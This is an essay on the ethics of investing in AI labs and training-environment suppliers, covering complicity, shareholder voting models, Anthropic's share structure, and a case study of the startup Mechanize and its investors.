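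If racing to build more capable AI is wrong, a shareholder who buys into a lab because they want it to win the race cooperates formally in that wrong. A donor who holds the shares only as a hedge, and would be relieved to see AI slow down, cooperates materially. The difficult case is an investor who dislikes the race but is counting on the profits. If they need the lab to win to get the money, a strict theologian could say that they intend the race as a means. The investor could answer that they would be just as happy if the lab got rich by selling its existing models. In either case, buying newly issued shares is more proximate cooperation than buying existing ones.

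A company that sells training environments makes the tasks on which labs train their models, so its cooperation is proximate. Its shareholders are one step further away, but they can't plausibly say they were backing some other business, because almost all of its revenue comes from labs. Whether their cooperation is formal depends on what they hope the tasks will achieve. Someone who invests because the company teaches models to report their own misconduct doesn't share the aim of racing, even if the tasks also make the models more capable.

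An index-fund holder's cooperation is material and very remote. They didn't choose the lab, their money goes to earlier shareholders, and the lab is a small part of what they own. Saving for retirement seems a good enough reason for cooperating this remotely. This view is more plausible than Langtry's view of funds, which would forbid most ordinary savers from owning a broad index fund if it could be expected to include a significant number of companies that persistently behaved badly.

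### Is it wrong to profit from a harm?

An investor can gain from a harm without helping to cause it. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström, 2017) defends the *Beneficiary Pays Principle*, which says that people who innocently benefit from an injustice have a special moral relationship with its victims and may have an extra reason to help them. Critics object that it makes no moral difference whether one person's gain and another's loss came from the same injustice.

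Even if the principle is right, it covers what investors should do with their gains, not whether they should buy the shares. If a pension fund made money from a lab that had illegally copied authors' books, the fund's members might owe those authors something. Someone who bought the shares knowing about the copying wouldn't be an innocent beneficiary and would probably owe more. Giving the profits to AI safety work wouldn't compensate the authors, because the money would go towards preventing a different harm. Compensation would also be impossible if the harm were human extinction, because no victims would survive to receive it.

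Profiting from a harm can't by itself make an investment wrong. Shareholders in a burglar-alarm company make more money when burglaries rise, and few people would blame them. A donor who holds lab shares as a hedge has a similar motive, since they want money when the danger is greatest. But the donor owns part of a company they think is causing the danger, so any objection has to rest on ownership rather than profit.

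### What does owning shares say about the investor?

Wei Dai turned down Anthropic's offer partly to avoid signalling approval, but that was a worry about effects, because his involvement might have led other people to trust the lab more. A purely expressive objection would apply even if nobody ever found out about the investment. On this view, buying part of a company means treating its work as acceptable, which someone who believes the work endangers everyone shouldn't do.

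But owning shares has no fixed meaning. Activists sometimes buy a share to criticise a company at its annual meeting, and most buyers mean only that they expect the price to rise. A commenter on *Ethical AI investments?* argued that buying a computer helps Nvidia more directly than holding its shares, yet hardly anyone thinks that buying a computer endorses the race to build advanced AI.

Sandbu has a similar complaint about *moral taint*, the idea that people become morally stained merely by associating with a wrongdoer. He points out that innocent employees of Arthur Andersen and Lehman Brothers suffered for their employers' misdeeds, while most investors in such companies escape stigma. The expressive objection is most convincing against people who say one thing and do another, such as a campaigner for a pause in AI development who secretly owns shares in a lab. If the campaigner disclosed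 the shares, they would no longer be deceiving anyone, but they might still be inconsistent.

### Are clean hands worth anything?

The philosopher Joakim Sandberg doubts that investors achieve much by avoiding immoral companies. *The Ethics of Investing* argues that the standard advice to avoid them is too rigid, because it often rests on absolute rules with very austere consequences, and ineffective, because one person controls so little of the market. He made the second point again in *What are Your Investments Doing Right Now?* (2011). One alternative he defends is to earn as much as possible and give it to good causes, because the recipients' needs matter more than the luxury of investment returns.

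There is a good answer to the charge of rigidity, because Lepora and Goodin's factors and the Catholic distinctions both allow for degrees. An investor who avoids a lab's first funding round doesn't also have to give up index funds.

The objection that refusing to invest is ineffective is harder to answer. Someone who turns down a one-cent certificate from Sandbu's burglar isn't trying to reduce burglary but doesn't want anyone to burgle on their behalf, so it is no objection that burglary continues. But Sandberg could ask who benefits from the refusal. If the profits would have paid for a child's medicine, the child goes without it so that the investor can avoid taking part in a wrong.

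Sandberg's question is especially awkward for people worried about AI, since their profits could pay for work to reduce the danger. Complicity gives them a reason not to invest, but a large enough expected benefit can probably outweigh it. An investor who plans to keep the money has no such benefit to weigh against complicity, so even a weak reason might rule out the investment.

### Choosing for everyone who thinks like you

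In another argument, only effects matter, but they are counted differently. Suppose you play a game against an exact copy of yourself, in which each of you can cooperate or cheat. Whatever you choose, your copy will choose too, so you should cooperate. AI safety researchers extended this idea in *functional decision theory*, according to which you should choose as if you were deciding for everyone whose reasoning matches yours.

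Jaan Tallinn concedes that this makes it fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it. He says he uses the theory's name loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like him. He thinks he and Dai are similar enough for the comparison to make sense.

Considering investors as a group rather than individually can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 safety-minded investors each put $1 million into a new lab. If one withdrew, other investors would replace 90% of the money, so each investor seems to add only $100,000. If all 100 withdrew, the lab might replace only half the money and lose $50 million, or $500,000 per investor. In the main example of the break-even test, this would cut the ratio from 68 to 14. But all 100 investors' donations count too, so reasoning this way doesn't automatically favour refusing to invest.

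Dai, whose refusal Tallinn had in mind, doesn't accept the argument. He finds it unclear how to apply such theories in practice, and relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His best guess is that very few people's decisions are linked in the way the argument requires, and that you may be choosing for little more than copies of yourself in other possible universes. People differ in their tolerance for risk, their moral views and their opinions of AI companies, and none follows a clean decision theory. He thinks the decisions of powerful future agents might be linked in this way, because they could simulate one another's reasoning.

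Another participant suspected that a looser version of the theory, allowing for partial similarity, could still work for humans. A different participant thought the theory could influence only other people who believe in it. If you refuse to invest because of functional decision theory, someone who has never heard of it won't refuse for the same reason.

Dai's doubts are convincing when applied to investors who have never met. A small group of friends might reason alike, but they also talk to each other and can influence one another that way.

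His doubts don't affect the older moral question, "What if everyone did that?" That question is about whether a rule is fair, not what other people will do, so it applies even if people's decisions aren't linked. But the answer depends on how one describes the rule. If everyone who feared AI invested in labs, the labs would have more money and respectability. If they all also gave away 80% of the profits, AI safety groups would have far more money too. Kagan adds that such tests conflict with the idea that whether an act is right should depend on its own consequences, so a consequentialist has little reason to accept them.

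### Who do these objections apply to?

Some of these objections apply only to people who think the lab's work is wrong. An AI enthusiast who buys Anthropic shares isn't a hypocrite, doesn't knowingly share a wrongful aim, and isn't one of the worried investors in Tallinn's policy argument.

The arguments about taking part, by contrast, depend on whether the work is wrong. If it is, even an investor who is enthusiastic about AI is complicit, though an honest mistake may reduce the blame. If it isn't, no investor is complicit, including one who feels guilty about owning the shares. The duty to avoid serious expected harm also applies to everyone, but people who disagree about whether faster AI is good will disagree about whether there is any harm to avoid. The objections apply to all investors most clearly when a company does something that nearly everybody recognises as wrong, such as defrauding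 its customers, but they would then apply equally to shareholders in any other industry.

A worried investor may therefore deserve more blame than an enthusiast who buys the same shares, because the worried investor believes the company is doing wrong and buys anyway. An enthusiast who never looked into the risks can be at fault for that, so it may be less unfair than it seems that thinking harder about the danger makes an investor's position worse. A worried investor can also argue that a particular lab isn't doing wrong, perhaps because less careful companies would otherwise lead the field. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic is about whether that is true.

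## Can shareholders make a lab or a supplier safer?

Langtry thinks it is acceptable to own shares in a badly behaved company if you are able and willing to stop the bad behaviour. Investors can try to stop it by selling their shares or refusing to buy any, which economists call *exit*, or by keeping their shares and using votes and persuasion, which economists call *voice*. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared the two in a mathematical model and found voice much more effective.

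### Why small shareholders vote for safety

In the model, a company causes some harm, such as pollution, unless it pays to prevent it. Paying is good for society if the harm, h, is greater than the cost, d. Investors care about their own money but also give some weight, λ, to other people's welfare. A purely selfish investor has a λ of zero, while one with a λ of 0.1 would give up as much as 10 cents to make others a dollar better off.

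Suppose shareholders vote on whether the company should pay. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company votes yes if:

λ × (h − (1 − s) × d) > s × d

The right-hand side is the investor's own loss. The brackets on the left contain the gain to everyone else, which is the harm prevented minus the cost to the other shareholders. If s is tiny, the investor's own loss is close to zero, and an investor with almost any λ above zero votes yes when h is greater than d. So if most shareholders own very little and care even slightly about others, the majority chooses what is best for society. Shareholders who vote no still pay their share of the cost, so nobody can avoid it by leaving others to pay.

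Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could either burn a toxic waste called PFOA or release it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm, but DuPont polluted the river. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company and would have lost $3.8 million from burning the waste, so they would have favoured it only if their λ was above about 0.01. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. (The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

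### A vote on delaying a new model

Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion could spend three more months testing a model before releasing it. The delay would lower the company's value by $10 billion and prevent $30 billion of expected harm to other people.

| Shareholder | Share of the lab | Own loss from the delay | λ needed to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with $10,000 of shares | 0.0000007% | $67 | 0.000000003 |
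| Founder | 1.4% | $140 million | 0.007 |
| Large corporate investor | 10% | $1 billion | 0.05 |

The saver votes for the delay even if they would give up only a third of a cent to make other people a million dollars better off, but the corporate investor votes for it only if they would give up at least about five cents to make other people one dollar better off.

Investors would have to care far more about preventing harm to get the same result by selling their shares as by voting. Sales lower the share prices of harmful companies, and some managers then pay to prevent the harm so that their share price recovers. But selfish investors buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales explain in *Exit vs. Voice*, a summary of their paper, that if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies change. Those who sell also have to hold shares in companies that have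 paid to prevent harm, which earn less but cost just as much to buy. They therefore bear most of the cost of the improvement, while voters split it with every other shareholder.

In the model, nobody sells unless λ × h is at least three-quarters of d. If all companies faced the same choice as this lab, an investor would sell only if they valued a dollar to others at 25 cents or more (a λ of at least 0.25). For every company to change, even the investor who cares least about others would have to meet that threshold.

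### When selling works better

If most shareholders are completely selfish, they vote down every costly safety measure. A minority that cares enough can then achieve more by selling its shares than by voting. Selling can also attract more attention. Broccardo and colleagues point out that the press covers a shareholder vote twice at most, but can report on a divestment campaign every time a famous person or institution joins. The publicity may change what other people care about, even if selling affects share prices as little as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate.

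Selling shares can also do harm by pushing companies into measures that cost more than they are worth. Once many investors have sold, one more seller may bear only part of the cost of the changes their sale causes. A very altruistic investor might then sell to prevent $9 billion of harm even though doing so costs $10 billion. Shareholders who vote make a similar mistake if they count the harm prevented but not the cost to other shareholders.

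Employees can also exit, by refusing to work for a company. Broccardo and colleagues expect this to be especially effective when the workers are hard to replace, and leading AI researchers are harder to replace than investors.

The model is less convincing for AI than for pollution because it assumes that everyone knows how much harm a measure prevents. Shareholders who agree that the delay costs $10 billion may disagree about whether it prevents $30 billion of harm or almost none, and a saver who thinks it prevents $5 billion would vote no however much they care about others. The delay may also prevent less harm if a rival releases a similar AI model in the meantime. People who own shares in several labs could impose a delay at all of them, but only if their shares carry enough votes.

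### Who can vote at Anthropic?

Broccardo and colleagues assume that shareholders can outvote a company's managers, but note that founders can prevent this by giving themselves special shares. Anthropic has done so. It has five classes of shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
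| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited | No |

Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders have 50.1% of the vote on the other directors and on shareholder proposals. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce that percentage, because the founders' single share always adjusts to 50.1%.

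Outside shareholders could still matter if the founders disagreed. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, and a majority usually decides. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if there is no majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A voters. The founders' control can also end 450 days after a period of 90 consecutive days in which fewer than three of them are eligible. The trust would keep its right to choose most of the board.

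Many earlier investors had no votes at all, including FTX and the members of the pooled vehicle that Wei Dai declined to join.

In the model, the trustees are nearly ideal voters. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, so their s is zero, and if they care about other people at all, they should support any delay that does more good than harm. The founders each own about 1.4% of the company, so they have more to lose. They need a λ of 0.007 to vote for the delay, or about 0.0014 if they regard the 80% they have promised to charity as no longer theirs.

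But the trustees don't vote on delays. They can't dismiss Amodei either, though they can replace the directors who have that power. Much therefore depends on whom they choose. When Anthropic filed to go public, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Critics have complained that at least one of the trust's choices for the board had no visible record of concern about AI catastrophe.

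An outsider who buys Anthropic shares to vote for safety therefore achieves very little. That may not make Anthropic less safe, because the same rules prevent investors who want quick profits from voting down an expensive delay. Whether the rules help depends on the founders and trustees caring more about the danger, and judging it better, than the average shareholder would.

### Influence without votes

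OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, but it hasn't listed them yet. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business since a reorganisation in October 2025.

Investors have influenced OpenAI without controlling its board. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. At the time, its directors had no legal duty to increase profits. But Microsoft, several venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom had valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

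This kind of influence depends on how badly a lab needs an investor's money or services. Amodei has acknowledged that the prospect of money in later rounds can give investors some "soft power", even if a lab refuses their conditions. That power is available to someone who might put in another $10 billion but not to someone with $1 million. Investors who put in billions usually want the lab to grow faster, so their influence may make it harder to slow down.

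### What have shareholders of listed companies tried?

Shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet, have tried voting. In 2026, 42 organisations and 14 individuals managing a combined $1.15 trillion signed a letter pressing the company to explain how it controls governments' use of its cloud and AI services, because they were worried about surveillance and military uses, according to CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech*. They supported a proposal asking for a report on the risks, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed it too, as Nolan reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). But the signatories owned only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures were enough.

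All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting failed. One proposal, to give every share equal voting rights, won 31% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support would have been about 96% without the shares held by the founders and other insiders, which carry ten votes each.

A 2025 proposal on human rights at Alphabet shows how much these shares affect the result. It won an estimated 11.9% of independent shareholders' votes but only 4.5% of the total. Those figures imply that independent shareholders cast only about 38% of all votes, so the proposal would have failed even if they had all supported it.

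Few proposals on AI do well at other companies either. Eight were due for a vote in 2026 at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart, and the one at IBM won 2.4% of the vote, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Shareholders also asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet how they would keep their climate promises as AI used more energy, but all three boards recommended voting no, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. These were requests for information, so even a win would not have required a company to delay a model.

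Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder. Staff at America's financial regulator, the SEC, used to advise companies on whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, but largely stopped for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none reached a vote. In 2025, when SEC staff still reviewed such requests, four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Across all American companies, shareholders voted on 334 proposals in the year to June 2026, down from 627 two years earlier, according to McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues' *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). Only about 7% of the proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

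Shareholder activism has had more success in other industries. Broccardo and colleagues cite research by Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, who found that companies facing proposals from environmental activists reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. No shareholder proposal is known to have led a major AI developer to delay or limit a model.

Meta's history suggests that the law can succeed when shareholder votes fail. Shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the same issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

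### What could an investor ask of a small supplier?

An early investor in a small supplier can set conditions before investing. The investor who leads a startup's first funding round often gets a board seat and can ask for a veto over certain decisions. An investor in a company that sells training environments might ask it not to sell to labs that have no published safety policy, or not to build environments that teach virology or AI research. They might also ask it to reserve a fixed share of its engineers' time for safety work, such as training models to report their own misconduct.

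No investor in an environment seller is publicly known to have obtained such terms, but startups rarely publish their investment contracts, so there may be private examples.

Founders with other offers will want something in return for accepting an investor's safety conditions, such as a higher valuation. Suppose that without the conditions, an investor could put $3 million into a company valued at $20 million after the round and get 15% of it. If the founders accept the conditions only at a valuation of $25 million, the same $3 million buys 12%, a stake one-fifth smaller.

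It is especially hard for shareholders to get a supplier to limit which labs it sells to. Most companies that sell training environments have so few customers that refusing one lab could halve their revenue. Refusing might also achieve little. If other sellers or the lab itself would make 85 to 90% of the same tasks, turning away a $1 million order deprives the lab of only $100,000 to $150,000 worth of tasks. Reserving time for safety work could have more effect, because few others would pay for that work, but the labs would still have to use the results.

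Large investors in a supplier have the same conflict of interest as the Bronfmans. Someone who owns 15% of the company bears 15% of the cost of every order the company refuses, so they may stop enforcing their own conditions when it is offered a big contract.

The conditions may not survive a sale of the company either. Broccardo and colleagues explain that a takeover can undo a shareholder vote to behave well. A company that has given up profits for the public good is worth less, so a selfish buyer can pay its shareholders more than the current price, reverse the policy and still make money. Mercor bought Deeptune within months of a funding round, so an investor's influence over an environment seller may be brief. A veto over any sale would help, but the investor would have to use it to block an offer that might make them rich.

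### Would it help if everyone owned the labs?

Bostrom proposes that people and governments all over the world buy shares in AI companies. Private companies would still develop AI, but governments would strengthen the rules on how those companies run themselves. Countries without a leading lab would receive some of the profits and have less reason to fear another country's success. The plan builds on existing property rights and company law, which may be easier than creating a new international agency.

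Wider ownership wouldn't by itself give the public control of Anthropic. At the offer price in its listing, buying one share for each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $664 billion and give them about 44% of the company, but seven founders could still outvote them all. One participant in the online discussion of Bostrom's plan wanted to dilute or redistribute existing holdings so that a few early shareholders didn't control the votes. Public ownership could also end up concentrated in one country. In June, OpenAI was discussing a possible stake for the American government, according to Mint.

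The windfall Dai objected to, for people he thinks made the world more dangerous, is already large. Anthropic's co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Bostrom thinks governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Each of Anthropic's founders owns around $20 billion of shares, so none would pay it, and the tax would have to start much lower to meet Dai's objection.

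Another participant suggested relying on legal liability, using a formula from the economist Robin Hanson:

damages = (M + H) × F^N

Under this formula, a company would pay for the harm its AI system caused plus a fixed amount, and that total would be multiplied by a factor greater than one for each warning sign that contributed to the harm. There are eight warning signs, such as the AI improving itself or deceiving people. If the fixed amount is $100 million and the factor is 2, an accident that does $1 billion of harm and involves three warning signs would cost the company $8.8 billion. The high penalties are meant to make companies take small accidents seriously, since nobody could sue after human extinction.

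Liability would also change the vote on delaying a model. The delay costs shareholders $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of expected harm to others. If the company expected to pay for all of that harm, the delay would leave its shareholders $20 billion better off, and even completely selfish founders would vote for it. Liability has this effect only if the company or its insurer can afford the damages.

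## If investing in labs is acceptable, is investing in their suppliers acceptable too?

Marcus Abramovitch, an early investor in Mechanize, thinks so. Mechanize sells training environments and, he says, all its revenue comes from AI labs, so anyone who accepts investing in the labs should accept investing in Mechanize too. Many people who worry about AI resist that conclusion, because Mechanize's founders want AI to take over all human work as soon as possible.

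### From Epoch AI to Google

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize in April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded in 2022. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that they promised on their website to "enable the full automation of the economy". The website gave the size of the market as about $60 trillion a year, the total paid to workers worldwide.

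The founders argue that full automation will come sooner or later, and that its benefits are so large that people should speed it up rather than delay it to protect jobs. They expect explosive growth, much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. They think most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, not from a few brilliant systems doing research. They give little weight to the danger that AI will escape human control.

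When people asked about wages, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that workers could earn more in jobs that AI can't do, but he plans to automate every job. He added that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare payments. That is true, but people who own no property or shares would then depend entirely on the government. The claim that automation is inevitable also limits the credit Mechanize can take, because the company would only be bringing the benefits forward, along with any dangers.

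Mechanize started with software engineering. One engineer builds each task, from the idea to the grader, in about a week, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). In August 2026, Mechanize's website still listed full automation as the long-term goal, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026).

In April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so investors in that round got about 1.8% of the company. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* names three of them: Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot. Other backers include Nat Friedman, who used to run GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has a stake in a business he writes about.

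By August Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's 35 or so staff and license its technology, in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. That is three times the April valuation of $500 million, which is still the company's latest, because the deal may cover salaries and licence fees as well as payments to shareholders. Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu, Mechanize's chief executive until then, had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers reportedly moved there too. Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize. The licence under discussion was non-exclusive, which would leave the company free to sell the same technology to Google's rivals.

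### Did the founders betray their donors?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor when he announced the company. Much of the anger was about money. Epoch had received a large part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker backed by Moskovitz and Tuna, and had sought donations and staff among people worried about AI. Some of them now felt they had paid to train the founders of a company that would speed AI up. One suggested that a charity whose views change a lot may owe its donors an offer to return unspent money.

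Others replied that Epoch had never promised to slow AI down. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, who stayed, said he had started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He wrote that he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI turning out badly from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. Barnett had also long been open about his doubts.

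Nobody in these discussions pointed to a promise the founders had broken. Donors paid for research and got it, so the complaint is weak as an accusation of betrayal, though it is a good reason for donors to ask what the people they fund believe. It is weaker still against Mechanize's investors, who took no grants. At least one AI safety funder still trusted Besiroglu. Manifund, a charity that gives individual experts $100,000 or more to grant to others, chose him as one of its AI safety grantmakers for 2025 when he was already at Mechanize.

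### The Falcon Fund exchange

In spring 2026 Manifund introduced the Falcon Fund, which makes grants for animal welfare, with a particular interest in how AI will affect animals. Abramovitch, who leads it, earned his money from poker, trading and advising a wealthy family's investment office, and had given away about $1.5 million, more than 60% of his lifetime earnings. In describing his AI safety record, Manifund wrote that he had "nudged his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize" and offered the company its first investment.

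Several readers asked why this counted as AI safety work, since Mechanize makes models more capable and its founders dismiss the main danger. Abramovitch said he wouldn't have included it. He said he hadn't nudged Erdil, who was starting the company anyway, and had invested because he expected a good return. He added that the founders had no trouble raising money and that his investment had replaced part of another investor's cheque. He also said he had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in the previous five months and would have given less without the investment, before making his argument about the labs.

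Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, took responsibility for the anecdote. He had included it to show that Abramovitch could spot talented people and persuade them to act. After talking to Abramovitch again, Chen corrected the story, saying that the main "nudge" had been to convince the founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for what they wanted to do.

Chen also defended Mechanize itself, which he considered good or at least neutral. He assumed that most businesses benefit the world, and cited a finding that companies keep only 2.2% of the value they create. He understood that Mechanize mostly sold coding environments to Anthropic, and on balance he favoured making Anthropic's models more capable, partly because he found its coding tool so useful. He said he would think the same if the main customer were OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He also liked it when people who shared his values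 got rich, because they often spend the money well, and he noted that Besiroglu had signed a public pledge to give to charity.

The 2.2% figure is about benefits that reach customers and everyone else. But if a product endangers people who never bought it, nearly all of that harm also falls outside the company, so the figure can't show that the benefits outweigh the harm.

One critic in the exchange also opposes investing in labs to fund donations, for reasons like Wei Dai's, and had turned down chances to invest. Abramovitch's argument can't persuade that critic because it assumes that investing in labs is acceptable.

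Abramovitch's connection to Mechanize is closer than the exchange suggested. In a separate discussion of the fund, he mentioned his work at the company, which he considers very important for AI safety but said he couldn't describe in much detail. Rocketlist's jobs listing, *Mechanize, Inc*, also shows his name beside the company, apparently as an investor. An employee who also owns part of a company has strong reasons to think well of it. It is less clear whether he still works there, since a third or more of the staff may have gone to Google, and IT之家 names only Besiroglu among them.

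### The missing premise

Abramovitch's argument needs a step that he didn't state:

1. Investing in AI labs is acceptable.
2. All of Mechanize's revenue comes from AI labs.
3. Whatever makes it acceptable to own a lab is also true of a company that gets all its revenue from labs.
4. So investing in Mechanize is acceptable.

He left out the third step, which isn't true in general, because an investor can't tell what a company does just by knowing who pays it. A gang that stole hospital records and sold them to labs as training data would also get all its revenue from labs, but owning lab shares doesn't require anyone to approve of the gang.

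A better defence is that Mechanize only does what labs already do themselves. Labs build their own environments, so anyone who owns a lab already owns an environment business. But people can accept a whole company because its good parts outweigh its bad ones. Suppose an investor thinks that a lab's safety research and its influence on rivals do 10 units of good, while its work on capabilities does 8 units of harm. The lab then does 2 units of good overall. A supplier that only helps with capabilities adds to the harm without adding to the good.

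Whether the argument works therefore depends on why the investor accepts owning a lab.

| Reason for owning a lab | Does it cover a supplier? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Others would have funded it | Usually | Other investors wanted the same shares |
| The profits go to good causes | Yes | The supplier earns more than an ordinary investment, and the investor can get the money out in time |
| This lab is more careful than its rivals | Rarely | The supplier works only for that lab, and keeps doing so |
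| Shareholders have influence | Sometimes | The investor sets terms early, and the terms still bind after staff leave |
| AI progress is good | Yes | Progress is good whichever lab makes it |
| The holding is a sliver of an index | Only for large listed suppliers | The investor didn't pick the company |

### Would others have funded Mechanize?

Companies that sell environments for AI models can raise money easily. Plato, which builds imitation offices for AI models to work in, raised $16 million in October 2026 from backers including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Fleet, which copies programs such as Excel and Salesforce, was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, more than seven times its first-round valuation, according to The Information. Fortune reports that the OpenAI researcher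 Noam Brown invested his own money in Deeptune. Mechanize's founders were already well known in the field, so Abramovitch's claim that his money replaced someone else's is easy to believe.

Abramovitch's advice may have mattered more than his money. A nonprofit can't sell shares to investors or offer them to staff, so it would have struggled to grow as Mechanize did. If he persuaded the founders to start a company instead of a nonprofit, he had an effect that another investor's money would not have replaced. But they might have reached the same conclusion in a few weeks without him.

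Even a small chance that a company needed a particular investor can matter if the company does well. Suppose Mechanize had a 1% chance of never starting without its first investor, and that others would have done 85% of the same work if it hadn't started. If we value what Google got at $1.5 billion, the first investor was responsible for about $2.25 million of it on average (1% × 15% × $1.5 billion), which could easily be more than they invested. But nobody could have counted on such a deal in 2025, and most startups are never worth nearly as much to a lab.

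### Do the other reasons carry over?

Giving the profits away can justify owning a supplier just as it can justify owning a lab, but only donations the investor would not otherwise have made count. If Abramovitch would have given $300,000 without Mechanize, the investment accounts for only $150,000 of the $450,000 he gave. Tallinn can also say that his profits pay for work on the danger his investments may increase. Abramovitch gives mainly to animal welfare, and most of those grants do nothing about that danger, so he needs the stronger claim that the help to animals outweighs the danger, or else has to argue that the danger is small.

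A donor may also receive less from a deal like Google's than its size suggests. Some of Google's money may go to salaries, so someone who owns 1% of Mechanize can't assume they will receive $15 million.

The claim that one lab is more careful than its rivals is much harder to apply to a supplier. Chen believed that Mechanize mainly served Anthropic. A few months later, Mechanize's chief executive and at least a dozen of its engineers were at Google, which hoped they would help it compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who had invested in Mechanize to strengthen Anthropic had helped build a team for one of Anthropic's main competitors.

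Early investors can negotiate a right to block a sale of the company, but that right may be useless if the buyer hires the staff and licenses the technology instead, as Google did in the same deal. Any promise by Mechanize about which labs it would serve, or which environments it wouldn't build, would bind the company but not the people who had left it.

People who think AI progress is good can most easily accept Mechanize, for the same reason they accept the labs. If they also think, like Chen, that it doesn't matter which lab benefits, they have no reason to object to Mechanize selling to several labs. But they don't need Abramovitch's argument, because they could defend Mechanize directly by saying that it speeds up something good. The argument is most useful for persuading people with mixed feelings about labs, but their reasons for accepting labs are the least likely to apply to Mechanize.

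Mechanize is a private startup that index funds don't own. Someone who accepts a little Nvidia or Microsoft stock in their pension because they didn't choose it can't use that excuse for Mechanize shares, which they would have had to seek out.

### When is a supplier worse than a lab, and when is it better?

An investor who fears careless labs has more reason to avoid a supplier that sells to every lab, and bears more responsibility for what the supplier does later if it needs early money. Mechanize's critics put more weight on the founders' attitude to risk. That attitude would matter a great deal if they led a lab, because lab leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A seller of coding tasks doesn't make that decision, but it does decide what to build, and founders who see little danger have little reason to refuse an order for environments that teach models to do AI research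 or design viruses. To judge this risk, an investor would learn more from a list of the company's products than from its founders' essays.

The founders' views may matter more now that Besiroglu is at Google DeepMind. The Next Web reported that Google wanted the recruits to help evaluate its models as well as develop them. People who test models have some say in what counts as dangerous, and Besiroglu's doubts about the danger could make him less cautious. His experience measuring AI at Epoch could also improve the tests.

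A supplier's profit is a cost to the labs, which is one point in its favour. Suppose a lab pays $1,000 for a task that costs $600 to make. The other $400 goes to the supplier's owners, and if they donate it, money the lab might have spent on chips goes to charity instead. By contrast, a lab can keep its own profits and spend them on its next model.

But this favours suppliers that charge high prices, and new competitors push prices down. If a new investor's money brings another seller into the market and the price of a task falls from $1,000 to $800, a lab that buys 1,000 tasks saves $200,000, enough to buy 250 more. The new seller has then helped the lab, even if others would have made all its tasks anyway. So investing in a supplier can still do harm when the supplier is easy to replace, although being replaceable does make its work less harmful.

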